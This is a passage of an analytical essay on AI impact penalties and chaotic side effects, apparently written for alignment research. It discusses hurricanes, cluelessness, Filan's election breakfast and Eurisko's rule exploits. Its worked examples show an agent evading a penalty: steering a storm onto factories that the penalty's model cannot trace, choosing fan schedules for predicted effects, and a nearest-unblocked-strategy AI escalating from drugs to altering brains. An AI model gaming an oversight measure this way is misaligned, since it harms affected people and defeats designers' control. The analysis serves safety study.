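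Exact symmetry is rarer than this example suggests. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, notes that someone who helps the old lady becomes more likely to befriend her or fall in love with her son. Friederich therefore requires only that we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable consequences of either choice to be systematically and substantially better. This weaker condition is sensible for ethics, but an impact penalty of the kind in the table can't use it directly, because R counts changes in probability whether or not they are good. If the cooling agent's work let a technician go home early, the agent would incur a small penalty for every friendship this made more likely.

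### Changing an outcome without changing its probability

The indifference argument starts from ignorance. For chaotic systems there is also an argument from physics, which Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, works out for the butterfly and the tornado. Chaos pushes individual histories apart, but it also makes probability distributions converge. Take all the slightly different ways in which a butterfly might flap its wings and follow each one forward. The resulting weather spreads through the whole range of possible weather like a drop of ink in a glass of water. The same thing happens to all the ways in which it might not flap. After long enough,

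P(tornado | flap) ≈ P(tornado | no flap) ≈ P(tornado)

This holds even if the rest of the atmosphere starts in exactly the same state in both cases. Suppose the butterfly flapped and a tornado struck a certain Texas town a month later. Tornadoes are rare at any given place and hour, so if the butterfly had kept still, a tornado very probably wouldn't have struck there then. The tornado depended on the flap, even though the flap didn't make it more likely. Park describes changing something in the distant past as re-rolling the dice for everything in the present.

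The two ways of computing a penalty correspond to these two kinds of dependence. Forecast comparison measures whether the agent changed the probabilities, while expected change measures whether things would have gone differently without the agent. If the hurricane hits the fourth coast after the agent has run its fans, the residents would have had a 0.9 chance of being spared had the agent stayed idle, even though their risk beforehand was 0.1 whether or not it ran the fans.

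Park contrasts the butterfly with a man who sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. The sneeze also leaves the tornado's probability unchanged, but only because it comes too late to affect the tornado. Forecast comparison gives zero for both the butterfly and the sneeze, while expected change gives zero only for the sneeze. Theories of causation also differ on the butterfly. The flap didn't cause the tornado under theories that require a cause to raise the probability of its effect, but it did under some theories that rely on what would otherwise have happened. Park concludes that our ordinary idea of a cause is too indefinite to settle the question. A penalty needs a precise definition, so its designer has to choose one.

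The physical argument depends on Park's assumption that the weather is at least roughly chaotic in the textbook sense. The probabilities also become equal only after enough time has passed, so a fan's effect on this afternoon's breeze outside the building isn't symmetrical.

### The paralysis argument

Equal chances of harm and benefit are reassuring only if the two matter equally, and on many moral views they don't. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, illustrate this with a pair of enchanted dice. You get one dollar for rolling them, but a below-average result saves someone's life and any other result kills someone. Most people who believe that doing harm is worse than failing to help would refuse to roll. If causing a death counts twice as much as saving a life, and the two results are equally likely, the expected value of each roll is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 lives,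 which a dollar doesn't make up for.

But driving to the supermarket is also a gamble with other people's lives. It delays other drivers, which changes who is born, and so causes some fatal accidents and prevents others for as long as there are roads. Staying at home has unforeseeable consequences too, but these are mostly harms that a person allows, which the same moral views count as less serious than harms a person does. Those views therefore imply that we should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd and use it as an argument against the views. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a demanding duty to improve the very long-term future.

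An expected-change penalty leads to the same conclusion for a similar reason. It penalizes every change and rewards none, so sparing one coast doesn't make up for hitting another. Forecast comparison avoids paralysis, and the replies that MacAskill and Mogensen reject help show how much it exempts to do so.

Lenman's reply is that people may disregard effects they can't foresee. This needs a line between foreseeable and unforeseeable, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that no fixed probability can supply one. Suppose a button has a chance of killing one person that lies just under the threshold for disregarding it. You are about to press it when you learn that it would in fact kill a million people, with the same probability. Surely you should think again. Forecast comparison has no threshold of this kind. It exempts effects that are *equally* likely with and without the agent, however likely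 that is, and pressing the button raises the chance of death from zero. (It would, however, give the same R for one death as for a million, unless the designer weighted the outcomes.)

A second reply is that nobody can reasonably object to an action that leaves everyone's prospects at least as good as before. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance with an AI on board that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients. Every resident is as likely to be a patient as a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. Buying it still seems wrong. This is a good objection to judging actions by people's overall prospects, but forecast comparison is stricter. Buying the ambulance makes it more likely that an ambulance runs someone over, so a penalty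 that tracks road deaths by cause would count this increase, whereas running the fans does not raise any coast's chance of a hurricane.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider chaos a red herring in this debate. Non-chaotic systems can also be sensitive to small changes, and chaotic systems often keep a large-scale order that small disturbances don't break. That order matters for an impact penalty because it is why an agent can scatter the tracks of storms while leaving their number about the same.

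### Where the symmetry fails

Some systems amplify small disturbances in only one direction. *Does butterfly affect?*, an online essay, uses the example of supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until an impurity gets in, then freezes throughout. A commenter objected that this isn't chaos, because any disturbance tips the water into the same stable state. As an analogy for chaos, the commenter suggested asking whether a long sum of whole numbers is odd or even. Changing any one number from odd to even flips the answer, and changing another flips it back.

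Contagion can also amplify an agent's accidental effects. A delivery robot might carry an infection from one hospital ward to a patient in the next. If each patient infects two others, the tenth round of infection brings 1,024 new cases. The outbreak would not have happened if the robot had stayed in its charging bay, and no equally plausible chain of events leads from staying there to an outbreak. A blackout can spread in the same one-sided way. If an agent starts all its chillers at once, it can overload a power line, which shifts the load to neighbouring lines until they fail too.

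Forecast comparison handles these cases correctly if the agent's model includes them. In a dust-free laboratory, supercooled water might have a 0.01 chance of freezing today by itself and a chance of 1 if the agent drops a speck of dust in it, so R = 0.99. In a dusty kitchen, the water would almost certainly freeze anyway, so R is close to 0. This matches the essay's point that in the messy real world, some other impurity would have triggered the freezing a moment later.

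The problem arises when the agent's model omits the amplifier. A robot that knows nothing about germs predicts the same number of infections whether it moves or not, so R = 0. R is also 0 for the hurricane, so its value alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. With the hurricane, the probabilities really are nearly equal until the agent can predict individual tracks, so R would stay at 0 even if the agent learned much more about the weather. With the infections, R = 0 is an error that basic knowledge of germs would correct.

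A model can also include the effect but leave its direction uncertain. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness, and gives the example of donating malaria nets. Saving children's lives probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, but nobody knows how to weigh them. Unlike the two stories about the old lady, these arguments aren't mirror images, so the principle of indifference doesn't help. Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

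Complex cases are awkward for a penalty even if the distinction holds. Suppose a cooling agent makes data centres much cheaper to run. One economic model predicts that energy use will fall, and another predicts that it will rise because companies will build many more data centres. The chance of high energy use is 0.5 without the agent. With the agent, it is 0.3 under the first model and 0.7 under the second. If the agent gives both models equal weight, its overall forecast is 0.5 and R = 0, although both models predict a real difference. Greaves suggests that a rational person in such a situation might hold a set of probability functions rather than just one. If the agent measured the size of the change under each model and then averaged, R would be 0.2. The hurricane's R would still be 0, since every ordinary weather model gives each coast the same chance with and without the fans.

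The result depends on how finely the agent divides its uncertainty. If it treated each exact state of the atmosphere as a separate model, the hurricane's R would return to 0.9. Forecast comparison and expected change are therefore two ends of a scale, and a designer can choose a point between them.

Friederich's rule of thumb is that unforeseeable effects are usually harmless to ignore if the causal link is fragile, but usually not if it is robust. A fragile link holds only because a vast number of other details happen to be just so, like the link between helping an old lady and the birth of a particular child. Its effects can usually be ignored because those other details were just as necessary. A robust link, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, holds in a wide range of circumstances. By this test, the track of a hurricane is fragile, while an infection that doubles with every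 round is robust.

### Unknown victims and many copies

Yudkowsky raised a blunter objection to penalizing only foreseeable effects, asking whether an agent could then release poison into the environment as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. The answer depends on what the penalty tracks. Suppose a coolant leak will kill ten people in a city of a million, where about 10,000 people die each year and the figure normally varies by about 100.

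| What the penalty tracks | Without the leak | With the leak | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a given resident dies of coolant poisoning | no risk | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 |
| All deaths in the city | about 10,000 | about 10,010 | 0.04 |
| Deaths from coolant poisoning | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The leak and a hurricane that lands on a random coast both have unknown victims, but the leak adds ten deaths, while the hurricane doesn't add to the number of hurricanes. Forecast comparison shows the added deaths clearly if it tracks deaths by cause, but barely at all if it tracks only the total. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted some of this blurring. They suggested tracking a whole county's electricity use instead of the AI's own, so that the AI's ordinary consumption would be lost in the noise, but ten deaths can be lost in the same way.

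The problem gets worse when many copies of the agent run at once. Suppose a thousand copies operate in a country with a million deaths a year, give or take about 1,000, and every copy has the same leak. Each copy compares the actual world with one in which it alone is switched off. It finds ten extra deaths on top of about a million, which gives R = 0.004 and, at a weight of 0.5, lowers its utility by 0.002. Almost any gain on the task outweighs that. Together the copies kill 10,000 people, ten times the normal variation, and a penalty on their combined effect would be close to its maximum.

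If the copies made independent errors, some raising the number of deaths by ten and others lowering it by ten, the net effect would typically be a few hundred more or fewer deaths. But copies of a single model are likely to share its errors, and then the effects add up. Effects on storm tracks don't add up in this way, because a thousand cooling agents leave the outcome no more random than one does.

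### Apricots or biscuits

The difference between scattered and repeated effects also matters in the story of a breakfast that decides an election. In Filan's version, from *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, Charlie is a fickle voter with the deciding vote. Without the AI, Charlie would have eaten apricots and voted for Alice. Charlie would prefer biscuits, an ordinary breakfast that any cook might make, but would vote for Bob after eating them. On Filan's reading, Armstrong and Levinstein want the AI to make the biscuits. Existing penalties typically lead it to make apricots.

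We can test Filan's worry about selection pressure by imagining a thousand tied elections, each between an incumbent and a challenger, in which an AI cook makes breakfast for each deciding voter. If breakfast sways the voters in no consistent direction, incumbents win about 500 elections with or without the cooks, with a standard deviation of about 16. About half of the individual results change, but the changes favor neither incumbents nor challengers. If a good breakfast leaves voters slightly more satisfied with whoever is in office, so that 55% of them choose the incumbent, incumbents win about 550. That is a shift of about three standard deviations, which no cook intended or needed to know about.

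Filan's objection succeeds when the breakfasts push in a consistent direction. Armstrong and Levinstein's defence, that any trivial thing could have swung the vote, is fair for any one of the thousand cases. But minor accidents push both ways, so they wouldn't have produced the extra 50 incumbents.

Filan also describes Armstrong's variant, in which the AI can cook a "mega-breakfast" that is more delicious and nutritious than anything else available and too intricate for anyone else to make. Charlie will vote for Norman after a normal breakfast and for Meg after a mega-breakfast. Filan is unsure but leans towards the normal breakfast, and takes this as a reason to favour apricots in the original case. The mega-breakfast does seem more worrying than biscuits, because biscuits could have happened by accident anyway, while only the AI can supply a mega-breakfast. If the AI supplied them everywhere,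 any effect on voters would also be the same everywhere.

The disagreement is partly about what the cook knows. Armstrong and Levinstein's voter is unpredictable, so the cook makes the same election forecast for either breakfast, and R = 0. In Filan's version, breakfast determines the vote. If the cook knows this, biscuits raise Bob's chance of winning from 0 to 1, and forecast comparison gives the maximum penalty even if the cook only wants Charlie to enjoy the meal.

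## Deliberate exploitation: routing a goal through effects that cost nothing

Charlie's cook only wanted a satisfied customer. A cook with a stake in the election would have a reason to serve biscuits to influence the vote, and would incur no penalty for doing so if the impact measure couldn't connect the biscuits to the vote. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on Arbital, Yudkowsky argues in general terms that agents will find openings of this kind.

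Suppose an agent's best plan is X, and its designers add a penalty P to discourage it. The agent searches again with the same goal and picks the best plan that P doesn't penalize. Plans similar to X are probably useful for the same reasons, so the new best plan is often X′, a near copy of X that differs just enough to escape P.

### Patching a goal

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power, it discovers that it could give people heroin. Its programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalize every drug on the prohibited list, and it considers researching a new one. They penalize forcible drugging by the AI, and it plans to build a separate machine to drug people, then to pay humans to do it, then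 to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After a penalty for persuasion, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Later it considers altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then it is too capable for anyone to edit its goals against its will.

In symbols, the agent in round i maximizes Uᵢ and arrives at a plan Xᵢ. The designers then subtract a penalty Pᵢ:

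Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

The new objective produces good behaviour for a while, because the agent hasn't yet thought of a plan that scores higher than behaving well. Once the agent can consider more plans, it finds Xᵢ₊₁, the smallest change to Xᵢ that avoids Pᵢ. Each patch therefore fails only after it has passed its tests.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky limits the argument to agents that meet three conditions. The agent must search for plans by their consequences, so that X and X′ both score well on the same criterion. It must also work in a domain too complicated for anyone to check all the neighbours of X. If an agent avoids the centre square in noughts and crosses, we can verify that no other square is strategically almost the same, but nobody can do this for every chemical that resembles heroin. And the agent must lack an exact criterion for what its designers value. Chess is complicated too, but a chess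 program has an exact test for which positions count as a win, so its programmers don't have to keep patching the definition of winning.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the argument mostly shows that this kind of design is hopeless. He doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize something and then rule out bad solutions with improvised penalties. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents will search a rich space for the best plan, and he expected that even the alternatives Christiano preferred would end up doing so. Christiano's doubt also applies to an agent that maximizes u − μR, because it still searches for the best plan under a penalty. An impact penalty is less improvised than a list of banned drugs, though, because it is meant to cover everything at once.

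A real example is Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built to search for new designs and rules of thumb. He entered it in a national tournament of a space-combat game. *EURISKO* explains that each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. The game's designers had modelled the problem on a computer and thought that about 20 enormous ships would be best. Nobody connected with Eurisko had ever played the game or seen it played. Eurisko's fleet won in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules in ways that nullified most of the fleet's unusual features, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

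*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes some of the loopholes. The rules required each fleet to hold some of its tonnage away from the battle, in ships that carried fuel. Eurisko's fleet used warships as its fuel ships, and whenever a ship at the front took moderate damage, it swapped places with a fresh one from the rear. The organizers made swapping slower. Under the new rules, one tactic was for a damaged ship to fire on itself and sink, so that it wouldn't reduce the agility of the rest of the fleet. This also got the damaged ship out of the line, but without the manoeuvre that the organizers had restricted. Lenat thought the rule changes opened more loopholes than they closed.

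Another pair of designs was less alike. Eurisko's 1981 fleet included a tiny, extremely agile ship that had no weapons and could not be hit. The organizers banned it, and the 1982 fleet relied partly on a ship with massive weapons and no defences. Eurisko had a rule of thumb to try extreme values, and banning one extreme still left the opposite one available.

Eurisko had help from Lenat, who went through its results about every 12 hours of computing time and removed rules that looked wrong. He gave Eurisko only 40% of the credit for the win. The game also suited the method unusually well, because its rules were written down and a simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent looking for ways to exploit the weather would need a comparably good simulator of the atmosphere.

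### A storm as the next-best plan

Yudkowsky applied the same argument to impact penalties. If the best plan without the penalty has a high impact, the best plan under the penalty may be a similar one that doesn't count as having an impact because of a gap in the definition. The more a perfect penalty would have lowered the agent's score, the more the agent gains by finding such a gap.

To see how a hurricane could be the leak, suppose X is sabotage. The cooling agent cuts power to an industrial region, the factories stop, and the air outside its data centre cools. The penalty counts the change in the region's electricity use, so X is no longer worthwhile. The agent considers closing the factories in other ways, such as bribing officials, faking an evacuation order or setting fires. These all change something that a long list of tracked variables would include, and an ordinary model of the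 world can connect those changes to the agent.

The hurricane closes the same factories that sabotage would, so it serves the goal for the same reason. Physically, it has almost nothing in common with a power cut, and it begins with a fan schedule that looks like any other. A penalty that tracks factory output should still catch it, since output falls just as far, but only if the penalty's model can predict the chain of effects from the fans to the storm to the landfall. Even a crude model predicts that factories without electricity will stop, but very few could predict that a particular rhythm of warm air in April will stop them in August.

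It is also easier to add another patch in the happiness example than in the hurricane example. Programmers can penalize heroin without penalizing garbage collection. But a penalty on every disturbance of the weather would stop the agent from cooling at all, so designers who want a useful agent have to leave some butterfly effects uncounted. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Alex Turner started, Krakovna repeated the warning that leaving such effects uncounted might give an agent an incentive to cause them deliberately.

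### Ten coasts with foresight

The ten-coast example shows when this incentive exists. Whether the agent idles or cools normally, each coast has a 0.1 chance of being hit. Suppose the agent can also run its fans in an odd pattern that sends the storm to the industrial coast with probability 0.8 and to each of the other nine coasts with probability of about 0.022.

Closing the factories adds 0.10 to the agent's task utility. The odd pattern raises the chance that they close by 0.7, which adds 0.07 to expected task utility, but it also makes cooling less efficient, which lowers it by 0.02. Expected task utility therefore rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

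With forecast comparison, R is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of probabilities:

R = ½ (0.7 + 9 × 0.078) = 0.7

The next table shows what happens when the designer computes R in other ways.

| How the penalty computes R | R, normal cooling | R, aimed storm | U at μ = 0.5, normal | U at μ = 0.5, aimed | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the agent's own forecast for each coast | 0 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Normal |
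| From a weaker weather model | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Aimed |
| From the number of hurricanes | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Aimed |
| As the expected change in landfall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Aimed |

In the second row, the weaker model gives every coast a 0.1 chance whatever the fans do, so it detects no effect from them. In the third row, there is one hurricane either way. In the last row, the expected change is 0.9 for both options, so the penalty is large but doesn't affect the choice between them. Raising μ doesn't help in any of these three rows.

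The first row is safe for a general reason. R measures how much probability the agent moves from some coasts to others. Moving probability from the least useful landfall to the most useful one gains at most 0.10 per unit, so moving 0.7 gains at most 0.07. If μ is above 0.10, the agent always loses more through the penalty than it gains from steering, however accurately it steers. (Because the odd pattern also wastes some cooling, a weight just above 0.071 is enough here.)

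Deliberate exploitation therefore requires the agent to foresee a useful effect that the penalty R does not count. This can happen if the agent plans with a better model than the one used to compute R, or if both use the same model but R omits the feature that the agent is controlling. Otherwise, R penalizes any useful effect that the agent foresees.

Designers could easily create a gap between the agent's model and the penalty's without meaning to. The agent may keep learning about the weather after they have fixed the penalty's model, or they may build the penalty with a simulator that takes less compute because it has to run at every step. They might even choose a weak model on purpose, as Krakovna considered in 2019, so that the agent isn't penalized for accidental butterfly effects that the model can't predict. This works as intended as long as the planner can't predict them either.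 In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna suggested limiting the agent's own ability to model its effects, which would make it less useful.

In the calculation above, normal cooling has an R of 0 because the agent can't tell where the storm would go by itself. The agent could still steer the storm without knowing this, by making repeated small corrections. Similarly, someone balancing a broom on one hand can make it fall in any direction with a few small pushes, without being able to predict which way it would have fallen alone.

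The results would change if the agent could also forecast the undisturbed storm. Suppose it assigns 0.8 probability to the storm hitting the seventh coast if the agent stays idle, and 0.8 to it hitting the second if the agent cools normally. Normal cooling and aiming then both have an R of about 0.78, so the penalty no longer discourages aiming. At a weight of 0.5, running the odd pattern to push the storm back to the seventh coast is better than either, scoring about 0.87 with no penalty. Yudkowsky foresaw something similar, an agent that builds a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. Such an agent steers hurricanes deliberately, but because the penalty measures them. People on the seventh coast might still object that the agent could have spared them and chose not to.

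### How much selection can do

The agent in these examples only needs to recognize which of its ordinary options happens to lead to a hurricane, without knowing how to construct one. Chaos makes this easier in one respect. Even very similar fan schedules lead to unrelated weather after enough time, so each schedule is effectively an independent draw from the range of possible storms.

Suppose there are 100 schedules that cool the servers equally well, and each has an independent 1% chance of bringing a storm to the right coast. An agent that picks one without regard to the weather gets the storm 1% of the time. With perfect foresight, it picks a schedule that works whenever there is one, and the chance of that is

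1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With 459 schedules the chance reaches 99%. Far more are available, because twenty separate decisions to run a fan or leave it off already give about a million combinations. By choosing among them, an agent with perfect foresight could almost always bring about an event that normally happens once in 100,000 tries. Each schedule is harmless in the sense that anyone might have chosen it.

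Even a poor forecast would help the agent. Suppose 1% of schedules would bring the storm, and the agent's model correctly flags 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 schedules, it would flag 80 of the 100 that work, along with 495 that don't. If the agent chose a flagged schedule at random, it would fail most of the time, but the chance of a storm hitting the coast would rise from 1% to about 14%.

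Many effects are a matter of degree, such as how much rain falls on a region. Let the outcomes of the 100 schedules follow a normal distribution, and let ρ be the correlation between the agent's predictions and what actually happens. The best of 100 predictions is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The outcome follows the prediction only in proportion to ρ, so choosing the schedule with the best prediction gains, on average,

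2.5ρ standard deviations

| Correlation ρ | Gain from 100 schedules | Gain from 1,000,000 schedules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Doubling the quality of the forecast doubles the gain, but it takes about ten thousand times as many schedules to do the same. When ρ = 0, adding schedules has no effect.

A correlation of 0.1 hardly matters for one storm, but over 100 independent storms the gains add up to 25 standard deviations of a single storm. The random variation in the total is only about 10, so the total is about 2.5 of its own standard deviations from where it would have been by chance. Filan worried about the same selection pressure in the case of the tied elections, but here the agent supplies the direction. A penalty applied to each storm separately would detect little of this effect.

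The incidental and deliberate cases are thus two ends of one scale. An agent at ρ = 0 changes the weather without being able to predict where storms will form, while an agent at ρ = 1 can choose where they form, though both may run the same search over the same schedules. No value of ρ marks the point where accident becomes exploitation, but the agent's *reasons* may differ more sharply. An agent that picks a schedule solely for its predicted storm is using the chaotic channel deliberately, even if its prediction is nearly worthless. If ρ is 0 but the agent trusts its model, it will expect a gain of 2.5 standard deviations and get nothing on average, while still bearing the drawbacks of the odd fan pattern.

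An agent's position on the scale matters only if some outcome of the chaotic system affects its score. If landfalls don't affect its score, the agent won't rank its schedules by them, however good its forecast.

Eurisko shows how a search can move along the scale from accidental to deliberate exploitation. One of its otherwise terrible fleets happened to contain the tiny unarmed ship, and Lenat reports that opponents could never completely defeat that fleet. The program was built to turn lucky results into design rules, so it could then include such a ship on purpose. It had also designed, more or less by accident, fighters that could fly into battle without a carrier, but at first it failed to recognize how good they were. A cooling agent that recorded its fan schedules and the weather that followed might go through the same stages, if the atmosphere ever repeated itself closely enough for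 the agent to learn from those records.

### Modest goals and longer lists

Giving the agent a modest goal does not by itself prevent deliberate exploitation. Armstrong and Levinstein already wanted task utility to be bounded, which limits how much the agent can gain from a hurricane. But in the ten-coast example, u never exceeds 1 and the agent still aims the storm. It has reason to do so as long as normal cooling leaves some utility to gain and gaining it adds no penalty.

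A goal that can be completed, such as keeping the servers below 25 degrees until September, only partly removes the incentive to steer the hurricane. An agent that was sure of succeeding would have no use for colder air, but agents are rarely completely sure. If normal cooling succeeds with probability 0.990 and idle factories would raise this to 0.995, an agent that maximizes its chance of success will still steer the hurricane if doing so has no drawback. If the odd fan pattern cools less efficiently and so lowers the chance of success by 0.01, the agent will cool normally. Such goals therefore help most when normal methods nearly always work and steering through chaos has some drawback. An agent that accepts any plan above a fixed score has no reason to prefer the hurricane, but it may still pick that plan. A quantilizer, which chooses at random among its better plans, is less likely to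 do so.

Another response is to track more variables. If R counts only hurricanes worldwide, the designer can add landfalls on each coast. The agent might then close the factories with a drought that dries up their water supply, or a month of fog that stops their deliveries. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, an online post, gives a household example in which a robot learns not to break white vases, breaks a blue one, and then needs further patches for red and mauve-turquoise vases. The post suggests that an AI could instead learn the general rule behind a set of patches. Given examples such as "don't break vases" and "don't vacuum the cat", it might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children.

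A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argued that neural networks may already lean this way, because they tend to learn smooth, simple rules, and "break only the vases that aren't white" is more complicated than "don't break vases". Another replied that this fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than whatever they meant to teach. For a penalty on weather, simplicity could favour either rule, since "leave the factories alone" and "don't do anything that the penalty's model can trace to you" are both simple. The post's author later wrote that it no longer really reflected their views.

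The designer may do better to choose variables by where they lie in the causal chain. Storms, droughts and fog all help the agent through the same last steps, in which factories close and the outside air cools. If R tracks the outside air temperature, and the agent's score depends on the weather only through that temperature, the agent can't gain from any of these routes without changing it. The bound from the ten-coast example then applies again, so a large enough μ removes the incentive whichever route the agent finds, and the designer doesn't have to list the routes.

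This fills the gap in the list of tracked variables, but the penalty's model must still predict that the fan schedule will lower the temperature in August, and a model that couldn't predict the hurricane probably can't predict its effect on temperature either. The agent may also be able to reach its goal without changing the tracked variable. If a hurricane put the data centre's customers out of business, the servers would have less work to do and would run cooler whatever the weather. Tracking the servers' temperature would cover that case, but the agent would then be penalized for changing it, which is its job.

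### Turner's reply

Turner objected to how Krakovna and Filan had framed the problem. Turner defined an event's impact on someone as the change in how well they can achieve their goals, rather than how far the world ends up from some other state. Rearranging the air has no impact if everyone can still achieve their goals as well as before, however many molecules move. Turner thought that separate "effects" were vague mental constructs, and that designers should therefore ask a question that isn't about butterfly effects.

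Attainable utility preservation follows from this idea, and it does well in the simplest version of the ten-coast example. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to keep the factories on the industrial coast running, worth 10 if they run and 0 if they don't, and for now that the agent acts only once. If it does nothing, the factories survive with probability 0.9, so the goal is worth 9. The goal is also worth 9 after normal cooling, so the penalty is zero. After the agent aims the storm, the goal is worth only 2, so R = 7/9, or about 0.78. The agent is therefore penalized for aiming the storm but not for scattering it, which is what a designer would want. Krakovna expected much the same in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Every action in a chaotic world leads to a different future, but breaking a vase still makes it harder to achieve a goal that rewards vases, so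 a penalty on lost options can work despite the chaos.

The result depends on the choice of auxiliary goals. Krakovna worried that randomly drawn goals, which had worked in gridworlds, would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules in the real world. Filan raised the related point that choosing the goals amounts to choosing a representation of the world. If that representation is too far from what people care about, the penalty will either rule out every action or fail to cover the harm. Turner asked what would happen in the chaotic cases if the only auxiliary goal were survival, worth 1 if the agent is still active and 0 if not, and left the question open.

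If the hurricane has no influence on whether anyone switches the agent off, survival is worth the same after every option, R is 0, and the agent aims the storm. If the hurricane also disrupts the agent's operators and raises the agent's chance of staying active from, say, 0.90 to 0.97, then R = 0.07/0.90, or about 0.08. The gain from aiming is 0.05, so only a penalty weight above 0.64 stops the agent. A penalty based on a survival goal therefore counts a hurricane only to the extent that it makes the agent more or less secure. That fits Turner's concern with agents that gain power, but it gives little protection to a coast whose residents have no influence over the agent.

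If the agent acts many times, the penalties on all the steps together could come to much less than 0.78, because attainable utility measures what the agent *could* still do. After the first puff of air, the agent could still change its mind and steer the storm out to sea, so its attainable utility for keeping the factories running barely falls and the puff incurs almost no penalty. The same is true of the next puff. At some point the storm comes too close to turn, but doing nothing for one step would also bring it closer, so the stepwise baseline attributes that part of the loss to the passage of time. A penalty on *changes* in power also misses the agent's power to steer storms, because the agent has that power whether or not it uses it.

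Finally, the agent has to estimate how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal. If it has put far more effort into forecasting for its own task than for an auxiliary goal such as keeping factories open, it may estimate that the fans make no difference to the factories even while it plans to use the fans to close them. The penalty would then again miss an effect that the planner is relying on.

### Catastrophe from competence

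The argument so far has relied on particular leaks. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to prove more generally that almost any fixed objective about outcomes leads to disaster once the agent pursuing it is capable enough.

In the model, a designer's true preferences are a reward function r\*, which gives each possible outcome a value between −1 and 1. The agent doesn't know r\* and instead maximizes a proxy r̂. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. The agent knows exactly how its environment works. The model also assumes that knowing which outcomes the agent can reach gives no information about which ones are good, and that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

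Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with two others. One knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like a robot that runs a randomly initialized network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The other knows everything about the world and maximizes an arbitrary reward function, so it rearranges the world into something people would almost certainly hate. A catastrophe is any result whose value is below a safety threshold V†, which lies between the values of these two agents' results.

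Their main theorem gives the least information about r\* that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V†, ε)

Here I is the amount of information in bits. The number p is the greatest chance that a fully informed agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might find itself in. The small number ε is roughly the value of maximizing an arbitrary reward, with an allowance for its spread, and D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities:

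D(V†, ε) = V† log₂(V†/ε) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − ε))

D grows with the difficulty of identifying one safe outcome. The designer has to identify many, because most safe outcomes turn out to be unreachable and the proxy must rank enough of them to include one that is reachable.

With V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes, which would be difficult but not impossible for a designer to provide. For an AI that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem therefore depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are and how hard it is to reach a chosen one.

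Another of their theorems concerns less capable agents. If some ignorant policies do better than others, then however little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimized to some degree, produces an agent that does better than the harmless, ignorant one. In their model, then, a mistaken objective that is useful in a weak agent can be disastrous in a strong one. The selection arithmetic follows the same pattern. At ρ = 0, an objective that rewards idle factories does no harm beyond the storms the agent would have caused anyway.

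The theorem doesn't carry over directly to impact penalties, and the main text discusses neither them nor chaos. The theorem requires a proxy that the designer could write down without knowing the environment, but R depends on the environment because it compares the actual world with one in which the agent does nothing. If R were a fixed function of the outcome, u − μR would be another proxy and the theorem would apply. An impact penalty also assumes that worlds similar to the one we would have had anyway are probably acceptable, which lets a designer convey a great deal about r\* just by pointing at the present world. The theorem excludes this assumption. A second version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but the groups are still independent of each other, so the present world has no special status.

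The result is more relevant to outcomes that R doesn't distinguish, such as the different places where a hurricane might land. Among these, the agent's preferences come entirely from u. If u rewards idle factories, a stronger agent will get them more reliably, and the penalty doesn't discourage this. Marklund and colleagues say that a designer can usually patch a failure after finding it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument about nearest unblocked strategies.

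They also conclude that the danger comes from competence, not incompetence. This partly reflects their definition of catastrophe, which requires ignorant behaviour to be safe. This assumption is plausible for a robot lying on the floor and for an agent that scatters hurricanes without changing their number, but less so for the hospital delivery robot, whose ignorance of germs could start an outbreak.

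## How much prediction and control steering through chaos requires

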